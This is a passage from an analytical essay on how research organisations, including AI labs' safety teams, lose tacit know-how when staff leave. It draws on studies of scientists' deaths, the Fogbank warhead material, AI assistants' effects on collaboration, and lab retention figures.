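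Kush notes that hubs, the people at the centre of a network, can become overloaded when a task is complex. In the 2018 experiment, the hub had to combine information from three people for 35 minutes. A researcher who coordinates the safety tests for a new model may have to deal with dozens of people for months and have little time to teach a newcomer.

Argote and colleagues suggest that organisations might combine centralised teams with frequent rotation of members to get both efficiency and new ideas. This would be risky for an AI lab, because a safety team could lose years of shared experience with each rotation, whereas the groups in the experiment lost only half an hour.

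The experiment tested only part of Licorish and MacDonell's proposal for highly connected teams. They wanted several people to know the same things, but Argote and colleagues gave every member different information. The experiment's fully connected groups gained nothing from a replacement and may have suffered, which seems to count against the proposal. A fully connected group in which two people understood each part of the software might have coped much better.

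Argote and colleagues also did not test groups that lost someone and got no replacement. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, points out that teams often have to manage without a replacement, yet researchers have mostly studied the effects of newcomers. The lack of a replacement matters most when the person who leaves is a hub. If the hub of a four-person hub-and-spoke group leaves and nobody takes over, the other three can't reach each other, whereas they still could in a fully connected group. The experiment therefore tested hub-and-spoke groups under the condition that suits them best, with a trained successor ready to step in immediately. A lab that takes six months to fill a post would have no successor during that time.

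## What happened when research organisations lost scientists or know-how

Outside laboratory experiments, people may leave because their work is already going badly, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their departure. Sudden deaths largely avoid this problem, because a heart attack has little to do with how well a project is going. Economists have used them to study the people left behind over years, whereas experiments on small groups last about an hour.

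A death is still an imperfect stand-in for a resignation. It allows no handover, and colleagues can't ask the person questions afterwards, so the loss is probably greater than if the person had resigned. But sudden deaths usually happen one at a time, so they can't show what happens when several colleagues leave together.

### Colleagues of scientists who died suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started from a list of 10,349 leading American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Each met at least one of seven criteria, such as heavy research funding, many citations or an early-career prize. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Most obituaries gave the cause of death. The researchers excluded 136 scientists whose colleagues could have expected the death, which left 112.

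They then matched the names on these scientists' papers to a register of American medical school staff. This gave them 5,267 star-collaborator pairs, or about 47 collaborators per star.

A collaborator's output might have fallen with age anyway, so Azoulay and colleagues compared each collaborator with scientists of similar career age and publication record whose own star collaborators were still alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collaborator goes from 4 papers a year to 3.5 after the star's death, while a comparison scientist goes from 4 to 3.75. The death then accounts for half of the collaborator's decline, or a quarter of a paper a year.

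Collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. For someone who would otherwise have published four papers a year, that is roughly one paper lost every three to five years. Few individuals would notice, but across 47 collaborators the loss equals the output of two to four average collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the fall was no larger when the star was more central in the network of coauthors, which suggests that the stars did not matter mainly because they connected people. The star's connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made no difference either. The fall was larger for collaborators who worked on similar topics to the star, and when the star's work was heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had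 lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

This is some evidence, though not strong, against judging a loss by how many contacts the person had. All the stars had many coauthors, so the comparison was between well-connected people and even better-connected ones. Coauthoring papers across a profession also differs from answering a team's questions every day. The register left out students and postdoctoral researchers, who may have learned the most from working in the star's own laboratory.

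### Helpful scientists and long-standing teams

A scientist can publish a lot without helping other researchers much, so Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured helpfulness separately from productivity by counting how often other researchers thanked a scientist in the acknowledgements of their papers. Oettl then followed the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died.

After a very helpful scientist died, coauthors published about as many papers as before, but of lower quality. The death of a productive scientist who was not especially helpful had no detectable effect. Georgia Tech, where Oettl worked, suggested in its summary of the research that such a death may even free some of the coauthors' time.

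Coauthors also suffered more when they lost someone who had commented on their experiments and manuscripts than when they lost someone who had supplied materials or technical work. Much safety work consists of this sort of criticism, such as telling a colleague that a test result looks wrong. The number of papers in Oettl's study stayed about the same, so a manager who counted finished reports might miss the loss.

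Acknowledgements are a better sign of help than the comment counts from the IBM teams, because the person who received the help writes them. They are still a rough measure, since authors may thank an eminent scientist out of politeness.

Inventors in the United States provide a much larger sample, and many of them work in companies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died early. They compared changes in these co-inventors' careers with changes in other inventors' careers over the same period. An earlier draft of the paper puts the number of deaths at 4,714. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have.

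Jaravel and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including disruption to the firm and the loss of the dead inventor's contacts. The effect came from close-knit teams. Long collaboration had made their members more productive together, and a survivor could not take that advantage to a new partner.

Training a second person in a skill would not protect a lab against this kind of loss, which the coverage model leaves out. If Ana and Dev can both draw out a model's full abilities, Dev still has that skill after Ana leaves. But if they spent five years learning to check each other's work, Dev may be less good at checking a new colleague's.

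The results for inventors seem to conflict with those for life scientists, whose closest and most recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because a medical school professor usually runs a separate laboratory and may write with a star only now and then, while inventors on the same patent have often built something together. Staff who work on the same safety tests in an AI lab are probably more like the inventors.

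### Newcomers after a star's death

Other researchers can benefit from the loss of a leading scientist. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. According to PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time*, the number of articles by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by about 40%, while the number by non-collaborators rose by an average of 8%. The articles by non-collaborators built on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

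The rise can make up for the fall, despite being much smaller in percentage terms, because a star's collaborators write only some of a subfield's articles. If everyone else wrote five times as many articles as the collaborators did, an 8% rise in their output would cancel out a 40% fall in the collaborators' output.

The 40% fall is also far larger than the 5 to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*. The 40% covers only articles in the dead scientist's subfields, while the 5 to 8% covers everything a collaborator published. If both figures are right, many collaborators probably kept working but changed topics. Similarly, a team in a company could stay busy after losing its leading expert while nobody continued that expert's line of work.

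A star scientist's ideas give collaborators promising problems and methods. But the same ideas also shape what the rest of the field considers worth doing, so a scientist with a different approach may expect rejection and go elsewhere. "If you're successful, you get to set the intellectual agenda of your field," Azoulay said in Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field*. The working paper *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* found that newcomers also faced social barriers and difficulty getting resources, so a star's death did not open every subfield equally.

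Something similar could happen in a safety team. If a respected evaluator relies on one type of test, colleagues who consider it inadequate may not say so until the evaluator has left. But a lab can't count on outsiders to fill the gap as a scientific field can. Anyone with the training and equipment can start publishing in a subfield of biology, whereas an AI company decides who may examine a model before its release. The lab also needs somebody to keep running the old tests until better ones are ready.

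### Scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed

In 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed political opponents and people with at least one Jewish grandparent from public service. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, reports that 13 to 18% of university researchers lost their jobs in the first two years. They included several Nobel Prize winners and were on average more accomplished than those who stayed. Some departments lost over half their researchers, while others at the same university lost nobody.

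This unevenness allowed Waldinger to separate the effect of losing colleagues from the regime's wider harm to German science. He found no sign that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians published less because their departments had lost people, even very good ones. Clarivate, which runs a large citation database, reports that Waldinger had expected the opposite.

An earlier version of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local professors was very important for doctoral students. Established professors depended on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked, and seem to have gained little from merely having an excellent scientist nearby. This fits the studies of sudden deaths, in which people produced less after losing someone they had worked with.

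A lab with many junior staff may therefore lose more when an expert leaves than a lab whose staff already have their own collaborators and methods. But German professors in the 1930s often worked alone or with an assistant. Members of a modern safety team share code, data and deadlines, so the experienced ones may depend on one another more than those professors did.

Even if the professors who stayed were as productive as before, their departments had become much weaker. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Departments that lost scientists still had lower output in the long run, while the smaller effect of bombing did not last. Losing stars did particular harm because they had attracted other good scientists.

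All of these studies measure output in papers, patents, citations or earnings, not whether people made worse judgements about danger. After someone leaves, a safety team might write fewer reports and still catch every serious problem, or write just as many and miss one. The studies are good evidence that losing a colleague can cause lasting harm to other people's work, but they don't show whether any particular know-how disappeared. The best evidence for that comes from cases in which people tried to reproduce something and failed.

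### Lasers that nobody could build from instructions alone

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins, the sociologist who later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, traced how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser in 1970. Published articles described the design of the laser, which was not especially complicated. Collins interviewed scientists at laboratories in Britain and North America about how they had gone about building one.

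Nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew about the laser but had never made one work was not enough. Some scientists failed even after talking to the same builders who had helped others succeed.

The failure of the go-betweens suggests that a person can be central to a team's communication and still pass on very little of its tacit knowledge. In the seven-person safety group, Emil links the testers to the trainers and can tell Farah what the testers found. But if testing is anything like building the laser, Emil could not teach Farah how to test. Two colleagues who work at the same bench may pass on a lot of tacit knowledge, even if they seldom write to anyone else.

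Collins also found that scientists could not tell whether they had learned the skill until they tried it. Laser builders could see that they had failed when their laser didn't work, but a badly run safety test can go unnoticed because a low score looks like a sign that the model is safe.

The study covered a few laboratories, and some of their scientists were rivals who answered questions but volunteered nothing more. Fuller written instructions might have helped some of the laboratories. But the instructions would have left out the length of the electrical lead, because the builders didn't know it mattered.

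### Whether people could forget how to design nuclear weapons

The laser builders could visit someone who had succeeded. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) considered what would happen if no such person were left. They argued that, contrary to a common claim, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented if countries stopped designing them and no new generation learned from the old one. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to redo some of the inventing instead of simply copying.

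Part of their evidence was historical. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it. The Soviet Union still didn't test a bomb until 1949, and Britain didn't until 1952. The rest of the evidence came from interviews with people at American weapons laboratories. Designers relied on computer programs that only approximated an explosion, and they needed judgement to know how far to trust the results. They had developed it over years by making predictions, seeing test results and working with more experienced designers.

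The historical evidence has another possible explanation, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The interviews are more convincing about judgement, although designers have some interest in describing their skill as hard to replace.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their claim by noting that anyone trying again would know the bomb had worked and would have better computers and materials. But they also thought that a country could lose some knowledge without disarming, for example if a ban on nuclear tests kept designers from checking their judgement. The United States had carried out its last explosive test in 1992.

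This would be a slower loss than a few resignations from a lab, because a whole community would have to stop its work and then retire. It is more like a lab not using a test or method for several years. Staff can lose practice even if nobody resigns, and by the time the lab wants to use the method again, the people who were good at it may have left.

### Fogbank

The United States soon had such a problem with a warhead material code-named Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The programme needed new Fogbank, which nobody had produced in quantity for years.

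According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the makers had kept few records of the process in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to produce the material had retired or left. The old plant was also gone, except for a pilot plant that could make only small quantities for testing.

NNSA knew about the danger from the start and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a material that was easier to make as a fallback. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA stopped funding the pilot work in 2003, though it resumed some of it in 2004. It dropped the fallback because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear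 tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way. NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | The government decides to end Fogbank production and dismantle the plant |
| 2000 | The W76 programme begins, with Fogbank among its highest risks |
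| March 2005 | Planned opening of the new plant |
| About March 2006 | The new plant opens |
| March 2007 | NNSA finds problems in the final batches of Fogbank |
| September 2007 | NNSA misses the date for the first refurbished warhead |
| Spring 2008 | The plant produces Fogbank successfully |
| September 2008 | NNSA completes the first refurbished warhead |

The programme overran its budget by $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the problems with producing Fogbank and $23 million on the substitute, which it took up again in 2007. The other $24 million kept the factory that assembles the warheads on standby, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills. Most of the overrun therefore paid for the consequences of not having Fogbank rather than for learning to make it. The $69 million excludes what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant.

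### The impurity that nobody had written down

Los Alamos published its own account of the restart in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes and summarises it. Because most of the original staff were no longer available, the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The Fogbank they made was purer than the old material and did not work as intended, because the warhead depended on an impurity that the old process had left in. Once the team understood this, they changed the process to make the new Fogbank as impure as the old material.

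The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity, so they probably didn't know that it mattered. If so, this part of the problem was not a loss of knowledge, and even thorough interviews with every retiring employee could not have revealed the impurity's importance. The old process had worked because people kept doing the same things with the same equipment, much as the laser builders kept copying the short lead.

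Staff who had handled the old material for years might still have helped by noticing sooner that the new batches were different, even if they couldn't say why. This is speculation, because the public accounts don't describe any attempt to bring the retired staff back.

The case also suggests that an apparent improvement can be dangerous when people don't know why the old method works. A purer material looks better, and someone who inherited a set of test questions might likewise think it better to remove the untidy ones. If those had been the ones that caught a model behaving badly, the test would be weaker and the scores would probably go up. No AI lab has publicly reported this happening.

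### Lost knowledge or poor management

NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In its August 2009 answers, which appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch. It conceded that retirements had made the job harder. GAO, however, wrote that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make the material.

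Both descriptions can be partly right. NNSA evidently had enough written information to build a plant and produce something close to Fogbank, but it did not have enough to produce Fogbank that worked.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons, objected to a newspaper report that treated the delay as a sign of fading expertise. The Center argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of technical skill. The dates give this some support. NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process, and the plant succeeded about two years after it opened. The late opening alone could therefore explain the warhead's one-year delay, and GAO noted that the plant and the warhead were delayed by almost the same length of time.

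The loss of know-how was largely predictable, and relearning it took about as long as NNSA had expected. This caused a delay because the agency had used up its schedule margin before the relearning began. An AI company preparing to release a model on a fixed date would have far less than two years to spare.

The groups involved had reasons to tell the Fogbank story differently. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, advocates of a new type of warhead had cited the loss of Fogbank and of experienced staff as arguments for replacing the old warheads. NNSA wanted to reassure the Navy. The account of the impurity is harder to dismiss as a talking point, because the weapons laboratory published it in a technical article after solving the problem.

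### Other lost recipes

Fogbank became famous because restarting its production went wrong, so the case can't show how often a gap in production leads to a loss of know-how. If the weapons complex restarted ten other processes without trouble, hardly anyone outside it would have heard of them.

Other materials had the same problem. Another GAO report with the same main title, *Nuclear Weapons* (2019), found that NNSA was running short of several specialised explosives and related materials, and that it had difficulty making more partly because of "lost recipes". Defense News summarised the causes as poor documentation of some recipes and too little practice of some processes.

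Staff called some of these substances "magic barrel" materials. In some cases, only one container or production lot had ever met the requirements, and the weapons programmes had been using it ever since. The people who made that batch may never have known why it was better than the others, in which case they could not have explained it even if they had stayed.

NNSA's contractors have been recreating some of the recipes. For the main explosive in one warhead, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out the process again in small test batches, then larger ones. They sent their specifications to an outside manufacturer, which made successively larger batches for Livermore and the assembly plant to test. NNSA had planned this kind of practice for Fogbank but cut it short.

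## What surveys and public records show about AI labs

No public study has mapped communication inside a frontier AI lab (one that trains the most capable models). Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as one lab's study of its own staff, research on AI assistants in other workplaces, co-authorship records, and estimates of how many people join and leave labs.

The labs themselves could map who communicates with whom. Slack, which sells messaging software, states on an undated page that OpenAI had more than 700 employees and had sent over 5 million messages since 2018. With access to such records, researchers could follow a leaver's former contacts, as others did with the instant messages of about 120,000 people at another company. Cook, Berente and Schecter analysed 25,260 instant messages from 14 interdisciplinary teams working on digital innovation with machine learning in *Closing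 Time*, and found that a sender's position in the network influenced messaging in the team. But a team that uses machine learning may work very differently from one that tests a frontier model.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming assistant. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*.

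Staff said they now start by asking Claude, the company's AI model, the questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90% of questions to Claude. Another relied on the team 80% less, but said the remaining 20% was crucial and still meant talking to people.

These percentages don't show how much less people talk to colleagues, because the first employee was also asking far more questions. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 40, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues still get six.

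About half of the staff said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Others worked more with Claude than with any colleague, and some saw fewer chances for mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but said those colleagues now got better answers and learned faster.

Junior staff who take their questions to Claude may learn more of what somebody has written down, but Claude has no access to what exists only in a colleague's head. One engineer mentioned having "a lot of intrinsic information" about the team's code that Claude lacked by default. A senior engineer who hears a question can also notice what the junior one has failed to ask, and so pass on relational knowledge that would otherwise go unsaid.

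The sample probably leans towards people with strong views about Claude. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a notice in internal Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly. The answers weren't anonymous and concerned the employer's main product, so staff may have exaggerated its benefits. Respondents also came from across the company, so the answers don't show whether safety researchers changed their habits more or less than other staff.

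The survey is also more than a year old, and staff have since handed over much more of their work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. One employee recalled that work used to run on small favours, each of which created "a little mutual awareness". The employee said that asking Claude was faster, but that every request was "a lost bid for human collaboration".

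Fiona Fung, who leads the Claude Code team, said on a podcast that the work could become lonely because everyone was working with agents so much (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The team started holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches. Fung said she learned something every time she watched someone else work, which suggests that her colleagues had know-how they weren't passing on in their normal work.

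There is less evidence from other labs. Rogelberg also reports that members of Meta's 6,500-person Applied AI team complained of menial tasks and little interaction with colleagues, but they seem to have objected to how Meta organised their work rather than to AI assistants.

### An assistant as a store of knowledge

An AI assistant with access to a lab's code, documents and past discussions could answer some questions that otherwise only someone who has left could answer. It could also record things that people don't bother to write down. If Goran had tested the dropped training choice with an AI agent, the transcript would probably show what went wrong, and a later team could ask the assistant about it.

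An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 hints at how this might work in safety research. Agents based on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with one another. Scores ranged from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours. Because agents exchange findings as text, a lab can keep a fuller record of their failed ideas than most people keep of their own. But humans chose the problem and decided how to score it, and a record of the agents' work might not explain those choices. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

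The best evidence that an AI assistant can spread experts' knowledge comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 support agents who received one. Productivity rose by about 15%, mostly among novices, as the assistant spread the top performers' knowledge, some of which may never have been in a manual. But support work produces huge numbers of similar conversations whose results soon become clear, while a safety team makes few release decisions and may never find out whether a borderline one was right.

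An assistant may also lead people to talk to one another more. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams received an assistant that could draw on the company's knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. According to HCL Review's summary of the trial, *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, they gained an average of 7.8 collaboration contacts and 5.2 knowledge-sharing contacts, compared with 1.1 and 0.8 in the other teams.

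This is good evidence that an assistant needn't isolate people, because the researchers assigned it at random and measured real working relationships. It is less clear what the result means for departures, because the trial counted contacts and didn't test what anyone could do without them. Specialists gained more contacts than generalists in the knowledge-sharing network. That made the firm less vulnerable to losing a specialist if colleagues used the contacts to learn what the specialists knew, but it created bigger hubs if colleagues just got used to asking them.

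### An assistant as a substitute for colleagues

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, found the opposite tendency. They asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to imagine about ten work situations each, most of which involved using AI, and to rate how inclined they would be to seek a colleague's help. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings averaged 0.24 lower in the situations where they had used AI.

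| Type of task | Fall in intention to seek a colleague's help |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Proofing | 0.26 |
| Seeking assurance about one's own view | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Searching for information | 0.12 (not significant) |

For safety work, the smaller fall for assurance is mildly encouraging, because a release decision depends on colleagues who will confirm or challenge a judgement. One participant said a colleague who had been through the same project added context that AI could not fully replicate. The larger fall for proofing is more worrying, because Oettl's study of immunologists suggests that scientists suffer most from losing people who criticise their work. A researcher who stops asking for criticism loses some of the benefit of it before anyone leaves.

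Participants were 0.31 points more willing to seek help when they used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than when they used it privately. Whether the assistant was general or specialised for the company made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the trial at the European firm, where employees with a company-specific assistant made more contacts. The trial deserves more weight, because Chow and colleagues measured what people thought they would do in a hypothetical situation. But both results could be right if an assistant answers the question at hand and also frees up time for other conversations.

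People who use AI carefully may also consult colleagues more. Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 software professionals for *When AI Joins the Team!*. Those who reported a clear sense of which tasks to give to AI, and of where their own knowledge exceeded the tool's, consulted colleagues more often (standardised coefficient 0.25). More consultation was associated with less fragmented knowledge in the team (−0.24). The effects were small, and the full chain from AI use through consultation to less fragmentation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The survey also can't show that AI caused the consultation, because conscientious developers might simply be good at both.

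The smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. In *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025), a panel of developers said they spent less time communicating, partly because AI could explain code and identify who wrote it. The researchers thought this might leave more room for deeper questions. But more than 90% of developers surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reported no change in how often they met or how many work emails they wrote. A survey about meetings and emails could easily miss the disappearance of quick questions across a desk, the change Anthropic's staff described.

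A person with an AI assistant may also have less reason to work with colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Given this result, a manager at a lab might reasonably assign one person to a job that two used to share, which would leave only one person who knows the work. The experiment wasn't designed to test what happens when that person leaves.

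Open-source projects offer the closest comparison with the IBM study. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) linked 13,360 conversations with AI assistants to the histories of 1,356 projects. After people began using AI, projects generally gained contributors and relied less on a few of them for code, but communication stayed concentrated. A truck factor based on code might therefore improve while the project still depends on the same few people for explanations.

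Better evidence may come from *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial registered by researchers at Georgetown and Oxford. It will test whether access to AI changes how often people consult teammates and supervisors, and how this affects their learning. The researchers plan to finish in February 2027.

### When nobody learns how the work is done

An AI assistant can solve a problem without anyone gaining knowledge they could pass on to others. An Anthropic employee explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of material irrelevant to it and learns how the system works along the way. Claude can go straight to the problem, so the employee learns less about the rest of the system.

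*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared pairs of programmers with people who worked with an AI assistant, and found that knowledge transfer happened in both groups. But only one person learns when working with an assistant, while two colleagues who work together can learn from each other, and both find out what the other knows.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that people using AI coding agents still need the kind of knowledge that labs lose when staff leave. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and used Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for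 novices and 15% for experts.

Most of the benefit of knowledge appeared between novice and intermediate users. A team that loses an expert might therefore manage well with an AI assistant and a competent colleague, at least in ordinary programming. But the ratings of knowledge and success came from the same transcripts, so a user who gave clear instructions and confirmed that the work was done could score well on both. Average success is also a poor guide to safety testing, where one misleading result can matter more than many routine ones.

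Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that people still had an advantage over AI in deciding what is worth working on, judging whether a result is reliable and recognising when to abandon an approach. A lab can lose similar safety know-how when people leave. The advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic picked 129 moments in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. In 51% of cases, its best model in November 2025 suggested a better step than the person had taken. Its best model in April 2026 did so in 64%. Because the test only included moments when the person had chosen badly, it doesn't show that the models generally have better judgement than people.

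If AI acquires this judgement, a lab might keep it when people resign. But the lab would still need a way to check the AI's opinion of a safety test, particularly if the test concerns the same model or a closely related one. Some Anthropic staff raised a version of this problem when they said that supervising Claude takes the skills people may lose by relying on it.

### Links between AI safety and AI ethics

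Outsiders can use published papers to map a network of AI safety researchers, but only by co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked people who had written a paper together, and their network included 4,564 authors with at least two papers each. The 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety researchers and ethics researchers. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the figure fell to zero.

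In any network with hubs, many of the shortest routes pass through them, so these numbers alone don't show that the connection between the two fields depends on a few dozen brokers. Roytburg and Miller therefore also calculated the figures for two kinds of artificial network. In one, they kept every co-authorship but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to.

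| Share of safety-ethics routes that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1% of authors, 100 removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5% of authors, 100 removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% would still lie on 52.9% of the routes, so the division between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points of the 58.0%. The rest would arise between any two groups of the same sizes scattered across this network. About 38 points would arise just because some authors have many more co-authors than others, as the comparison with rewired links shows.

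The fall to zero is even less informative, because it happens in all three networks. It most likely happens because the 100 people removed included everyone in the original top 1%, who could no longer be on any route. If Roytburg and Miller had chosen a new top 1% from those who remained, that group would almost certainly have been on some routes, since routes between the fields still existed and the top 5% were on 81.8% of them. The fall to zero therefore doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile.

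There is better evidence that the safety and ethics fields are separate. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. In total, 83.1% of co-authorships joined people in the same category, and removing 100 authors raised this only to 85.8%.

These findings are weak evidence about communication inside a single lab. Members of a safety team may talk every day without ever publishing together, and people who share a long author list may have hardly met. The conference papers also leave out industry technical reports, where a lab may describe its safety tests. Safety and ethics researchers can work for years without needing one another's answers, whereas the testers and trainers in the seven-person group depend on Emil to get a model ready for release.

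### How long people stay

The most widely quoted figures on staff retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that compiles data on tech workers. Fortune (2025) said they covered employees hired over the previous two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines them more precisely as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

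Zeki Data, a British data company, made another set of estimates from public information about 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table combines them with SignalFire's figures, including some on hiring that OODA Loop reports. The yearly losses are calculated from the two-year retention rates, assuming that people leave at a steady rate.

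| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent loss per year | Engineers hired per leaver (SignalFire) | Research and engineering staff hired per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 1.17 (Google) | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 2.07 | 3 |

Zeki's figure for DeepMind covers the third quarter of 2026 and is down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Zeki's other figures are for 2025.

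The yearly losses can replace the invented 20% in the earlier model of a lab with 40 skills. The lab would still lose about 4.5 skills a year at Meta's rate, 4.1 at OpenAI's and 2.3 at Anthropic's. The model's other numbers remain invented, so these results show only how much the retention rate matters.

Zeki's estimate of hires per leaver at Anthropic is 22, eight times SignalFire's estimate of 2.68. The two estimates may cover different jobs or periods, but SignalFire's is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's fast growth, which Zeki puts at about 152% a year for research and engineering staff. With 2.68 hires per leaver, a group of 100 could grow that fast only if about 90 people left during the year, which would be very surprising at a company that keeps 80% of its staff for two years. With 22 hires per leaver, only about seven would leave. The same calculation for OpenAI, using Zeki's growth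 rate of 97%, gives about 21 leavers for every 100 people at the start of the year. The results of seven for Anthropic and 21 for OpenAI are at least close to the yearly losses in the table.

Growth may be a bigger problem for tacit knowledge than departures. If a lab grows from 100 people to 252 in a year, at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year, even if nobody has left. At OpenAI's growth rate, the share would be about half. A lab growing this fast may keep nearly all of its experienced researchers and still have too few to teach everyone else. If newcomers took their questions to an AI assistant, experienced staff would have fewer to answer, but newcomers would have fewer chances to learn what those staff haven't written down.

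All these estimates cover whole companies or all research and engineering staff, and a safety team can have much higher turnover than the company as a whole. If ten people leave a safety team of 20 in a company of 2,000, the team loses half its members, but the company's yearly turnover rate rises by only half a percentage point.

The competition for researchers suggests that employers consider some people very hard to replace. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that labs place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who know how to direct AI research, even as they try to automate that research. But the pay a company offers someone mostly reflects what that person can do for its models and products. An evaluator who knows which safety results to distrust might be just as hard to replace but never receive a large offer.

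### What lists of authors can show

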